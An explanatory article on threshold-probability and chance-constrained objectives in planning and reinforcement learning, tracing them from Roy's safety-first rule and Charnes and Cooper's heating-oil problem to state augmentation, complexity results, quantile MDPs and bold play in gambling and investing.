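# Threshold-probability and chance-constrained objectives in planning and reinforcement learning

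## The two objectives and where they came from

Most theories of planning under uncertainty assume that a decision-maker wants the highest possible average payoff. With a threshold-probability objective, the planner instead maximises the probability that the total payoff reaches a fixed target. With a chance-constrained objective, the planner still maximises the average payoff, but only among plans whose probability of breaking a stated rule stays below a limit. Economists and operations researchers developed both ideas in the 1950s and 1960s for investors and for scheduling an oil company's production. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have since adopted them.

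### A robot with a deadline

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has observed. The return is the total reward the agent collects over one run, and it is random because the transitions are random. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities and has to improve its policy by trial and error.

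Take a robot that carries a crate of 100 glass vials across a hospital site. Its state includes its position, the time and the condition of the crate; its actions are directions and speeds. A delivery earns 100 points and each minute on the way costs one, so the return is 100 minus the journey time. The laboratory needs the vials within 40 minutes, which means a return of at least 60. One policy sends the robot through the yard, a short cut that lorries sometimes block. Another keeps to the corridors. Suppose that each policy has ten equally likely outcomes, listed here from worst to best:

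| Return in outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 20 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Corridor | 55 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 65 |

The yard policy has a higher average return than the corridor policy (71 against 62) but meets the deadline less often (in 80% of runs against 90%), so which policy is better depends on the objective.

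### Two ways to use a probability

Write G for the return, π for the policy and τ for the target. The target objective is:

maximise over π: P(G ≥ τ)

The target objective selects the policy with the highest probability of a return of at least τ. With τ = 60, it selects the corridor. If each run scores 1 when it reaches the target and 0 when it falls short, the average score is 1 × P(G ≥ τ) + 0 × P(G < τ), which is the probability of success. The target objective is therefore an ordinary expected-value objective with an unusual utility function, which is 0 below the target and 1 at or above it. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) wrote a threshold objective as the mean of a function that takes only the values 0 and 1.

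A chance constraint leaves the average in place and puts the probability in a side condition:

maximise over π: E(G), subject to P(violation) ≤ δ

Here E(G) is the expected return and δ is the violation limit, the largest violation probability the constraint allows. Suppose a run counts as a violation if a vial breaks, which happens in 3% of runs through the yard, where the ground is rough, and in 0.5% of runs through the corridors. If the limit is 5%, both policies are allowed, and the yard is better because its expected return is higher. If the limit is 1%, only the corridor policy is allowed. The violation probability is again the mean of a 0-or-1 variable, this time a step-shaped cost. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) instead use a variable that equals 1 when the robot stays inside a safe set of states for the whole run,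 and require its mean to be at least 1 − δ.

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, showed that no utility function can represent the preferences of an investor who fixes a limit on the probability of ruin in advance, because no gain in expected wealth, however large, can make up for the smallest excess over the limit. If the investor instead trades expected wealth against the probability of ruin at a constant rate, the matching utility is wealth minus a fixed penalty whenever wealth falls below the survival level. In Arzac's example, a limit of 55% on the probability of ruin selects a portfolio with an expected wealth of 0.97. A coin toss between a safer and a riskier portfolio has the same probability of ruin and an expected wealth of about 1.0, so no penalty for ruin, whatever its size, would lead an investor to pick the portfolio that the limit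 selects.

A chance constraint must also specify the event whose probability it limits. A single (or individual) chance constraint covers one condition, such as "the crate does not tip in minute 12". A joint chance constraint covers the event that any of several conditions fails, or that one condition fails at any time step. If the robot has a 1% chance of tipping the crate in each of 40 minutes, and the minutes are independent, the chance of tipping it at least once is about 33%. One safe way to enforce a joint constraint through single ones is to use Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Forty single limits of 0.025% therefore guarantee a joint limit of 1%. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that a good division of the total among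 the single constraints is usually hard to find, and that joint constraints can express more but single ones are easier to handle.

### Quantiles and tail averages

Papers on both objectives use terms from finance for the bad end of a distribution. One is value-at-risk (VaR), a quantile of the return. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, define VaR at level α as the smallest value λ for which P(G ≤ λ) is at least α. In the table, the 20% VaR is the second-worst outcome, which is 50 for the yard and 60 for the corridor.

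A requirement on a probability can usually be restated as a requirement on a quantile. For example, "the probability of a return of at least 60 is at least 95%" normally means the same as "the 5% quantile of the return is at least 60", because both require that no more than 5% of the probability lies below 60. The two forms can disagree only when the probability of falling short equals α exactly. The yard reaches 60 in exactly 80% of runs, so it meets the requirement "at least 80%", but its 20% quantile, by the definition above, is 50, so it fails the matching quantile requirement. This happens because every number between 50 and 70 separates the worst 20% of outcomes from the rest, and the definition takes the lowest. A convention that took the highest would give 70, and the two requirements would agree again.

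Geng and Xie's survey uses the same equivalence to interpret a single chance constraint as a limit on the VaR of the constrained quantity. Xia and Pan instead use it to find the policy with the highest VaR by solving a series of probability-minimisation problems. For each trial value, they minimise the probability of ending at or below it, and they raise the value as long as some policy keeps that probability under α.

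Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst stated fraction of outcomes. For the worst 20% it is (20 + 50)/2 = 35 for the yard and 57.5 for the corridor. Unlike VaR, it falls when the very worst run gets worse. When the fraction includes only part of an outcome's probability, CVaR counts only that part. The worst 15% of yard runs includes all of the worst outcome and half of the second worst, so the average is (0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 50)/0.15 = 30. The abstract of a talk, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, describes this as splitting the atom of probability at the VaR. This matters in practice because, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) note in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, models built on scenarios and finite samples commonly produce distributions with such atoms.

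Papers label CVaR levels differently. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the α-CVaR as the expected return in the worst fraction α of cases. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses costs and defines it as the expected cost in the worst fraction 1 − α, so a "95% CVaR" there covers the same share of runs as a "5% CVaR" in the earlier paper.

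### Limits on probability and limits on average cost

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning limits an average and leaves the probability of a violation alone. The designer attaches a cost to unsafe behaviour, adds it up over the run, and requires the mean total to stay below a bound b:

maximise over π: E(G), subject to E(total cost) ≤ b

This is an expected-cost constraint, and an MDP with such a constraint is a constrained MDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to convenience. Costs add up step by step just as rewards do, so an algorithm can combine the two in one weighted sum.

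Expected-cost constraints are convenient, but they cannot distinguish between policies with the same mean cost. Suppose the cost is the number of vials the robot breaks. Under one policy, it drops the crate and breaks all 100 vials in 1% of runs, and breaks nothing otherwise. Under another, it cracks exactly one vial in every run. Both policies have a mean cost of 1. A chance constraint can distinguish them, but which one it favours depends on the threshold the designer chooses. If any breakage counts as a violation, the violation rates are 1% and 100%. If only losing more than half the crate counts, they are 1% and 0%.

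The two kinds of constraint are closely related when the cost is 1 for every time step in an unsafe state. The probability of a violation is then at most the expected number of unsafe steps, because every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues describe how earlier authors used this inequality to replace a joint chance constraint with an additive one that is easier to solve. Any policy that satisfies the additive constraint also satisfies the chance constraint with the same bound, but the additive constraint can be far too strict. A policy that enters an unsafe state in 0.5% of runs and stays there for ten steps satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the bound of 0.01.

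Another option is to replace the mean cost with its CVaR. The robot-navigation paper does this, arguing that the mean neglects the tail of the cost distribution. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) treats CVaR limits and chance constraints as two versions of one learning problem.

### From safety first to heating oil

The economist A. D. Roy published "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" in Econometrica in 1952, the same year Harry Markowitz set out his mean-variance theory of portfolio choice. Roy's investor fixes a disastrous rate of return, d, and minimizes the probability of ending at or below it. This is equivalent to maximizing the probability of ending above d, which is the target objective with d as the target.

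Roy did not assume that the investor knows the whole distribution. As Pav (2015) recounts in *Safety Third*, the argument needs only the mean return μ and the standard deviation σ, and it runs through Chebyshev's inequality: the probability of landing k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². The disaster level lies (μ − d)/σ standard deviations below the mean, so

P(return ≤ d) ≤ (σ/(μ − d))²

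and the investor can push this bound down by choosing the portfolio with the largest (μ − d)/σ. With a mean of 8%, a standard deviation of 10% and a disaster level of −12%, the ratio is 2 and the bound is 25%. If returns follow a normal distribution, the true probability is only about 2.3%. The bound is loose, then, but for normal returns it ranks portfolios in the same order as the exact probability does. The ratio became famous under another name after William Sharpe proposed it in 1966 for comparing mutual funds. Roy had little patience with the standard alternative, writing that someone who asks for advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility". Pav remarks in a footnote that the rule can perhaps be written as expected utility after all, with a step function for the utility.

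Chance constraints came from an industrial problem. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were planning the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. Charnes and colleagues recalled in 1972 that the team first modelled the problem as a game against nature, which meant preparing for the worst weather that a hostile, all-knowing opponent could choose. That seemed a poor description of weather. Company policy was to meet all demand, but a few times the company had been unable to, and extraordinary outside measures had filled the gap. The team therefore wanted to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", and did so by attaching a probability to a constraint. Charnes and Cooper then published the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). The method finds decision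 rules that respond to events as they unfold, and the paper presents planning over time as its main use.

Four years later, Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, sorted the possible objectives into three models. The E-model maximises an expected value, the V-model minimises a variance, and the P-model maximises the probability of reaching a given level. All three can include chance constraints, so a planner may use both of the objectives defined above in one problem. Charnes and Cooper linked the P-model to Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means looking for a result that is good enough and then stopping. Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, expanded on the motive, explaining that people and firms often prefer a modest gamble with a high chance of success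 to a richer one that will probably fail. They accepted that "we gain nothing" from going past the target, and added that a P-model will therefore in general have many optimal solutions.

### Why engineers like a probability limit

Mestres and colleagues observe that safety requirements in robotics often come as probabilities in the first place, such as a limit on the chance of hitting an obstacle during a run. With a probability limit, designers don't have to decide how many minutes of delay a broken vial or a broken leg is worth. They can also use Boole's inequality to divide a limit for a whole system among its parts, as with the forty minutes of the robot's trip.

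An engineer can also test a limit by counting violations over repeated runs. If the true violation rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no violations in 300 independent runs would be less than 5%, so 300 runs without a violation are fair evidence that the rate is below 1%. Smaller limits require more runs, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million without a violation, so most engineers have to calculate the probability from a model instead.

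## Planning to maximise the chance of reaching a target

When the model is an MDP and the objective is the expected return, planners usually find the best policy by dynamic programming. They work backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. Rewards already collected don't affect this choice, because they add the same amount to every option. Under the target objective, however, they can change which action is best. A delivery robot with 25 minutes left may do best to take the slow, dependable corridor, but with 10 minutes left at the same doorway, its only chance of arriving on time may be to cross the yard.

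### A choice that depends on the running total

Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the problem with a process that has three states and one decision. The first step gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second state, the agent chooses between action a, which gives 0, and action b, which gives +1 or −2 with equal probability. The run then ends. The target is a total reward of at least 0.

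| First step | Total after action a | Total after action b |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 2 or −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 or −3 |

A policy that always chooses a reaches the target only if the first reward was +1, so it succeeds with probability 0.5. Always choosing b also succeeds with probability 0.5, whatever the first reward was. A policy that chooses a after +1 and b after −1 is certain to succeed in the first case and succeeds half the time in the second, so its success probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. However, its expected return is −0.25, compared with 0 for always choosing a.

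Randomising between actions does not raise the maximum probability of reaching the target. Xu and Mannor point out that a randomised policy amounts to choosing at random among deterministic policies. Its success probability is an average of theirs, so it cannot be higher than the best of them.

The best action can depend on the running total even when every step only adds to the cost. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example with a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. After a first cost of 1, the certain cost keeps the total within budget. After a first cost of 3, it would exceed the budget, so the agent should gamble. This policy stays within budget with probability 3/4, while always taking the certain cost or always gambling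 does so with probability 1/2.

### Adding the remaining target to the state

The remedy is state augmentation, which means adding a running total to the state so that step-by-step planning works again. Write x for the part of the target that the agent still has to earn, and T for the time at which the run ends. Let V_t(s, x) be the highest achievable probability of earning at least x between time t and the end, starting from state s. At the end, the agent has either reached the target or missed it:

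V_T(s, x) = 1 if x ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

At every earlier time, each action leads to a next state s′ and a reward r with some probability, and the reward reduces what remains to be earned:

V_t(s, x) = max over a of Σ P(s′, r | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′, x − r)

The sum runs over all next states and rewards. The planner computes the values for the final time step first, works back to the start, and records the best action for each combination of state, remaining target and time. During the run, the agent subtracts each reward from the remaining target x and looks up the next action.

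In Xu and Mannor's example, a first reward of +1 leaves a remaining target of −1, which action a is certain to meet, so the value is 1. A first reward of −1 leaves a remaining target of 1, which action a cannot meet and action b meets half the time, so the value is 0.5. The value at the start is the average of the two, 0.75.

The augmented problem is an ordinary MDP whose only reward is 1 at the end of a successful run. (Xu and Mannor count up from zero, while the recursion above counts down from the target, but the two are equivalent.) An ordinary MDP with a fixed horizon has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time, so an agent that knows the running total gains nothing by remembering anything else about the past.

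Yu, Lin and Yan introduced a version of this objective with costs in 1998, although Xu and Mannor later believed that nobody had studied the objective for MDPs with a fixed horizon. In the 1998 version, which later authors call the risk-sensitive MDP, the agent has to reach a goal before its total cost exceeds a threshold, and the augmented state includes the unspent budget. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2014), in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, write the recursion in three cases. A step that costs more than the remaining budget contributes nothing to the success probability. A step that reaches the goal within the budget contributes its full probability. Any other step contributes its probability multiplied by the success probability from the next state with the smaller budget. The recursion also handles dead ends, the states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, because their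 success probability is 0 even when their expected cost may be infinite.

### The price of large numbers

Augmentation multiplies the number of states by the number of possible running totals. If the rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total after T steps lies between −TK and TK, so each original state becomes up to 2TK + 1 augmented states. The work therefore grows with K itself rather than with the number of digits in K, which makes the algorithm pseudo-polynomial. Switching from minutes to milliseconds, for example, adds about five digits to each number but makes the table of values 60,000 times larger.

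Hou and colleagues measured the growth on randomly generated MDPs with 10,000 states, a single goal and costs between 0 and 100. They set the budget as a multiple of the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal:

| Budget as a multiple of lowest expected cost | Highest success probability | Groups of augmented states | Time, value iteration | Time, group by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 5.6 million | 38 s | 2.1 s |
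| 0.5 | 0.38 | 14.3 million | 146 s | 4.8 s |
| 1 | 0.64 | 31.8 million | 478 s | 9.9 s |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 49.2 million | 941 s | 15.3 s |

Value iteration, the standard method, updates every augmented state repeatedly until the values settle. Hou and colleagues avoid most of that work because the remaining budget never rises, so two augmented states can lie on a loop only if the steps between them use none of the budget. The planner can therefore sort the augmented states into small groups whose members can reach each other, and solve each group before the groups that depend on it. The version in the table works backwards from the goal and solves the problem for every budget up to the maximum, so an agent whose deadline changes during the run already has a policy for the new one.

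Rewards that are not whole numbers need rounding. Xu and Mannor round each reward down to a multiple of a step size δ. Each reward loses less than δ, so a run of T steps loses less than Tδ in total. If π̂ is the best policy in the rounded model, then for every policy π:

P(return of π ≥ τ + Tδ) ≤ P(return of π̂ ≥ τ)

The policy π̂ from the rounded model reaches the target at least as often as any policy reaches a slightly higher target. But a small change in the target can greatly change the probability of reaching it. Suppose one policy earns exactly 5.99 on each of ten steps and the target is 59.9. The policy always succeeds, but a planner that rounds each reward down to whole points counts only 50 and may reject it. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it compares π̂ only with the chance of reaching 69.9, which is zero for this policy. Rounding to hundredths would solve the problem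 but require 100 times as many running totals.

### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

Xu and Mannor argue that no algorithm can avoid this amount of computation in general, because a planner for the target objective could also solve the knapsack problem. That problem is to decide whether some selection of items, each with a value and a weight, has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

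The construction uses a chain of states, one for each item, in which the agent either takes the item or skips it. Taking an item of weight w earns its value, but the agent survives to the next state only with probability 1/2^w. Otherwise it enters a bad state and suffers a loss too large to recover. Survival probabilities multiply, so the weights add in the exponent, and an agent that takes items with a total weight of 5 survives with probability 1/32. A selection worth at least V and weighing at most W therefore exists exactly when some policy earns at least V with probability at least 1/2^W. For example, if the items are worth 6, 5 and 4 and weigh 3, 2 and 3, the only way to earn at least 11 with probability at least 1/32 is to take the items worth 6 and 5.

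The argument has a gap. Knapsack problems are hard only when the weights are very large, and writing the probability 1/2^w as a binary fraction takes about w digits. The description of the MDP can then be exponentially longer than that of the knapsack problem it represents, in which case a fast planner for MDPs would not give a fast method for knapsack problems. The conclusion still holds, because Haase and Kiefer's proofs avoid this problem and establish a stronger result.

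Haase and Kiefer ask whether the total cost stays within a budget with at least a given probability, when costs are non-negative whole numbers. They find that this question is PP-complete even for a fixed plan without loops, where the agent has no choices to make. PP is the class of problems that a coin-tossing program can answer correctly more than half the time, though possibly only slightly more, and it contains all of NP. So even checking a plan can be at least as hard as the knapsack problem.

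When the agent does have choices but the process has no loops, the question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof starts from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to add the next number on a list to a sum, and one of them tries to hit an exact total. The proof replaces the other player with chance. An agent on a budget has no obvious reason to aim for an exact total, since it is always allowed to spend less, so Haase and Kiefer construct a process that gives it one. The agent will almost certainly overspend eventually, but each unit of cost brings a tiny chance that the run stops early, which counts as a success if the agent is still within budget. The best policy therefore tries to spend exactly the budget.

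For processes with loops, Haase and Kiefer prove that the problem is EXP-complete if the condition may combine several inequalities, such as "at most 100 and more than 99". EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas this is only widely believed for NP-complete problems. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is equally hard with a single budget. State augmentation takes exponential time at worst, so for combined conditions there is little room to improve on it in general.

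### Worn machines and robot football

These are worst cases, and many practical problems involve small numbers. Xu and Mannor tested their algorithm on a machine that wears out in four stages. At each of 20 steps, the operator either leaves the machine alone, at no cost, or replaces it at a random cost. They computed one policy that minimises the expected cost and five that maximise the probability of keeping the total cost to at most 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. They simulated each policy 1,000 times, and each of the five had the highest success rate at its own target. This is mainly a check on the algorithm, because the simulator and the planner used the same model. With 1,000 runs, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the simulation cannot distinguish policies whose success rates are very close.

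Timed games are a natural case for small numbers, because goals come one at a time. McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, studied a simplified game of robot football that lasts 120 steps. At each step the team chooses one of three plays:

| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% |

The balanced play has the best expected goal difference, so a planner that maximises expected return would choose it at every step. The team would then win 44.2% of games, lose 44.2% and draw the rest. McMillen and Veloso instead give a win a reward of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and compute the policy with the highest expected reward. This policy switches to the offensive play when the team is behind late in the game and to the defensive play when the team is ahead. With the same plays, the team wins about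 50% of games, loses 35% and draws 15%.

The expected score combines two target objectives. It is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which equals P(goal difference ≥ 1) + P(goal difference ≥ 0) − 1. Augmentation works as before, because the final score depends only on the running goal difference.

McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random games in which every available play is more likely to concede a goal than to score one. The policy with the best expected goal difference had an average score of −0.066, so it lost more often than it won. The policy that took account of the score and the time remaining averaged 0.197. A weaker team can thus win more often than it loses by choosing when to take risks, at least against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, as in this model. McMillen and Veloso leave opponents who change strategy to later work.

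On 60 of the random games, approximate methods needed fewer augmented states than the exact method but had lower mean scores. The exact method needed 43,200 states on average and had a mean score of 0.170. A team that ignored the score until the last 80 steps needed 19,200 states, and its mean score was only slightly lower, at 0.161. A team that reconsidered its play every 15 steps needed 2,544 states, but its mean score fell to 0.096. The score seems to matter most near the end of a game, when little time remains for it to change.

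### Fixing the probability and maximising the level

A planner can also fix the probability and maximise the return that will be reached or exceeded with that probability. A doctor, for example, might want the highest level of health that a patient has a 90% chance of reaching. This level is the VaR of the return, and Xia and Pan maximise it by solving a series of target problems. Haase and Kiefer show that a binary search over budgets, which halves the range with each solution, needs only a moderate number of rounds, so fixing the probability is about as hard as fixing the target.

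Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, solve the problem directly. Their augmented state contains a risk level α, the probability of falling short that the agent can still afford, in place of the remaining target. Before each step, the planner divides this allowance among the possible next states. Let v_t(s, α) be the highest level the agent can reach from state s if it may fall short with probability α, and let q(s′) be the allowance for next state s′:

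v_t(s, α) = max over a and q of min over s′ of [r(s, a, s′) + v_{t+1}(s′, q(s′))]

subject to Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′) ≤ α

The minimum appears because a level counts as secured only if it can be achieved from every next state with an allowance below 1. Next states with an allowance of 1 are left out because the plan allows failure there.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-round gamble. The gambler first wins or loses $50 with equal probability, then bets either $20 or $100 on another even chance. Suppose the gambler accepts a 40% risk of falling short. This risk can be divided into 30% after a win and 50% after a loss, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. After a win, betting $20 leaves at least 50 − 20 = $30. After a loss, the 50% risk exactly covers the chance of losing the $100 bet, and winning it leaves −50 + 100 = $50. The gambler can therefore count on the smaller amount,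 $30, and no other division gives more. At the same risk, the gambler could count on only −$30 by always betting $20, or −$50 by always betting $100.

The risk level α lies between 0 and 1 however large the rewards are. One backward pass gives the best level for every α, so a planner can see the whole trade-off between risk and level before choosing a point on it. The hardness results still apply. Risk levels form a continuum, and an exact solution may have to distinguish a great many of them.

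In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) corrected several technical inaccuracies in this recursion and proved that it is valid for VaR, although the corresponding recursion for CVaR can fail to find the best policy. They define VaR as the highest value that fits the stated probability. Under this definition, the best VaR at a 25% risk level in Xu and Mannor's three-state example is exactly 0, which matches the success probability of 0.75 for a target of 0.

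### Learning without knowing the probabilities

To divide the allowance, the planner has to know the transition probabilities, and a reinforcement-learning agent does not. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, found a form of the recursion that works from samples. Let q(s, α, a) be the best level the agent can reach at risk level α if it takes action a first. Then

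q(s, α, a) = VaR_α [r(s, a) + γ × max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′)]

where s′ is the random next state, u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The random u works because of a standard fact about quantiles: anyone who picks a quantile level at random and reads off the corresponding value has drawn a random outcome from the distribution. The expression in brackets is therefore a random return, and the agent can estimate its quantile from experience.

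The learning rule is a variant of Q-learning, in which an agent stores an estimate for each state and action and, after each step, moves it towards the reward plus the estimate for the next state. The quantile version weights upward and downward moves differently. At a risk level of 25%, an outcome above the estimate raises it with weight 0.25, and an outcome below lowers it with weight 0.75, so the moves balance when a quarter of the outcomes lie below the estimate. Hau and colleagues divide the risk levels into a finite grid. They also smooth the rule slightly, because a quantile may not be unique and the estimates could otherwise drift between several values. They prove that, under the usual conditions on step sizes, the estimates converge to the solution of this smoothed, gridded problem. That solution only approximates the original one, but in their simulations the learned values approached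 those of a planner that knew the probabilities.

After each reward, the agent updates its remaining target by subtracting the reward from the current target and dividing the result by the discount factor γ. It then looks for the lowest risk level at which the new target can still be reached from the next state.

Hau and colleagues used a grid of 4,096 risk levels to plan policies for seven small problems, then compared the return that each method exceeded in about 75% of runs. Their policy reached 4.78 in a gambling problem, where the best alternative reached 3.14, and 968.3 against 957.5 in one of two inventory problems. The gains elsewhere were smaller, and in two problems several other risk-averse methods did equally well. Hau and colleagues also bounded the error from the grid in the same inventory problem. Rounding risk levels down gave a guaranteed level of 967.6, and rounding them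 up showed that no policy could achieve a level above 970.1.

*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) returns to a fixed target and includes the remaining target in the state given to standard learning algorithms. Its contribution is to combine this familiar augmentation with deep reinforcement learning, using a neural network to estimate the success probability because a table would be too large to store. The paper applies the method to a driver who must cross a road network within a time budget, a problem that transport researchers have studied since at least 2006. On a grid of 25 junctions, the direction the learned policy takes at the central junction depends on whether more or less than about 17 units of time remain. From the far corner, raising the time budget from 20 to 23 increases the probability of arriving on time from below one half to close to 1.

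However, Farhi's learning rule is flawed because it multiplies the success probability by the discount factor at every step, whereas Hau and colleagues apply the discount to the remaining target. Farhi's rule therefore maximises the true success probability only if the discount factor is 1, but the experiments use 0.99. A route of 8 links that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.99⁸ × 0.95 ≈ 0.88, while a route of 16 links that always succeeds scores 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85, so the rule would rank the less reliable route higher. Setting the factor to 1 fixes this for journeys with a time budget, which always end.

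Training took 44 minutes on a grid of 100 junctions and about 16.5 hours on a grid of 3,600. Exact algorithms can already solve the same routing problem when the driver knows the distribution of travel times on each road, and Farhi leaves the comparison with them to future work.

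## What the objective ignores above and below the target

Suppose an agent needs a return of at least 10 and has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Return if it succeeds | Return if it fails | Chance of reaching 10 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9.9 |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | 91% | −80.9 |
| C | 1,000 | 9 | 89% | 891 |

The target objective selects plan B because it reaches 10 most often, although its average return is by far the worst. The objective ignores how far a return lands above or below the target, so it treats plan C's 1,000 the same as 10 and plan B's −1,000 the same as 9. Correcting either fault alone would change the choice. If the objective counted surplus but treated every failure as a return of 0, it would select plan C. If it counted the full shortfall but capped returns at 10, it would select plan A, with an average of 9.9 against 9.89 for plan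 C.

### Caution when ahead, gambling when behind

In a problem with many steps, ignoring how far the outcome falls above or below the target determines how much risk the agent takes. Suppose the target is 10 and one step remains. An agent with 12 points would turn down an even chance of gaining 1,000 or losing 3, because the gain adds no value and the loss would take it below the target. An agent with 2 points would choose a 1% chance of gaining 8 and a 99% chance of losing 1,000 over a certain gain of 7, because the certain gain would leave it at 9.

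A player who has 25 and wants 100 can stake any part of the money at even odds, and wins each bet with probability 0.4. The player loses 20% of each stake on average, so not betting at all gives the highest average wealth. In their classic book on gambling, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that the best chance of reaching the target comes from bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. From 25, the player stakes 25 and then, after a win, 50, and reaches 100 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The player's average final wealth is therefore 16, compared with a certain 25 from not betting.

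Smaller bets look more prudent but do much worse:

| Stake | Chance of reaching 100 from 25 |
|---|---|
| Bold play | 16% |
| 25 each time | 12.3% |
| 5 each time | 0.2% |
| 1 each time | about 6 in 100 trillion |

This is because a player who always ends with 0 or 100 has an average final wealth of 100 times the chance of success. That average also equals 25 minus 20% of the expected total stake, so the best strategy is the one with the lowest expected total stake. Bold play means staking 25 and then, with probability 0.4, another 50, for an average total of 45, compared with about 63 for betting 25 each time.

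Bold play is not the only optimal strategy, as Shepp (2009) notes. A player with 37.50 has a 25.6% chance of reaching 100 whether they stake all of it or stake 12.50, which leaves them with either 50 or 25. According to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972), if the casino limits stakes, bold play remains optimal when the limit is the target divided by a whole number, such as 25 here. It is not necessarily optimal for some limits in between, such as 30.

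### An investor with a deadline

Unlike the casino's unfavourable bets, shares are expected to earn more than a bank account, but the target objective still leads an investor to risk everything. In *Reaching goals by a deadline*, Browne (1999) studied an investor who trades continuously and maximises the probability of having a given amount of money by a fixed date. The optimal investor ends with either exactly the target or nothing.

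Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, explain the strategy as a way of reproducing a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a share ends above a certain price and nothing otherwise. The investor chooses the price at which a contract paying the target amount costs exactly the money available. The probability of success is then

P(success) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(w/h) + θ√T)

where w is the investor's wealth, h is the amount that would grow to the target if left in the bank, T is the time in years, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The quantity θ is the share's average return above the bank rate, divided by its volatility, much like Roy's ratio.

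Krabichler and Wunsch consider an investor who starts with two-thirds of the target. The bank pays no interest, and the share has an average return of 6% and a volatility of 20%. They put the chance of losing everything at about 25%. The formula gives 23% over one year and 8% over ten. Leaving the money in the bank would preserve all of it, but the objective scores that choice zero.

Krabichler and Wunsch also ran the strategy on past returns of the S&P 500 share index, with $100 to start, a goal of $175 after four years and no borrowing. In one period, the investor stayed fully in shares and missed the goal. In another, the investor sold as soon as the money could reach $175 by earning the bank's rate for the remaining time. This avoided the 2022 fall in share prices, but the same rule would also have made the investor sell before a boom.

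In another of their examples, an investor's bank account will end just short of the goal, say by 0.1%. The only alternative is a start-up, where investing all the money would yield either about 2.7 times or about 0.37 times the amount needed. Most people would accept the tiny shortfall. The target objective requires the investor to put at least 0.06% of the money into the start-up, and it gives the same score to investing 0.06% as to investing everything, because both reach the goal exactly when the start-up succeeds.

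An obvious repair is to charge for a shortfall in proportion to its size. Krabichler and Wunsch show that this changes nothing for Browne's investor: the policy with the smallest average shortfall is the same all-or-nothing policy. In effect, the investor is buying claims on different market outcomes, and claims on a strong market are cheap relative to their probability. Under both objectives, it is best to buy the cheapest claims first, up to the target in each outcome, and to leave nothing for the outcomes that remain when the money runs out. Only a charge that rises faster than the shortfall gives the investor a reason to spread the money. In their ten-year example, the investor starts with 70 and wants 100:

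| Charge for a shortfall of x | Average final wealth | 5% VaR of final wealth | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 93.2 | 0 | 93% |
| x to the power 1.5 | 88.5 | 49.6 | 0% |
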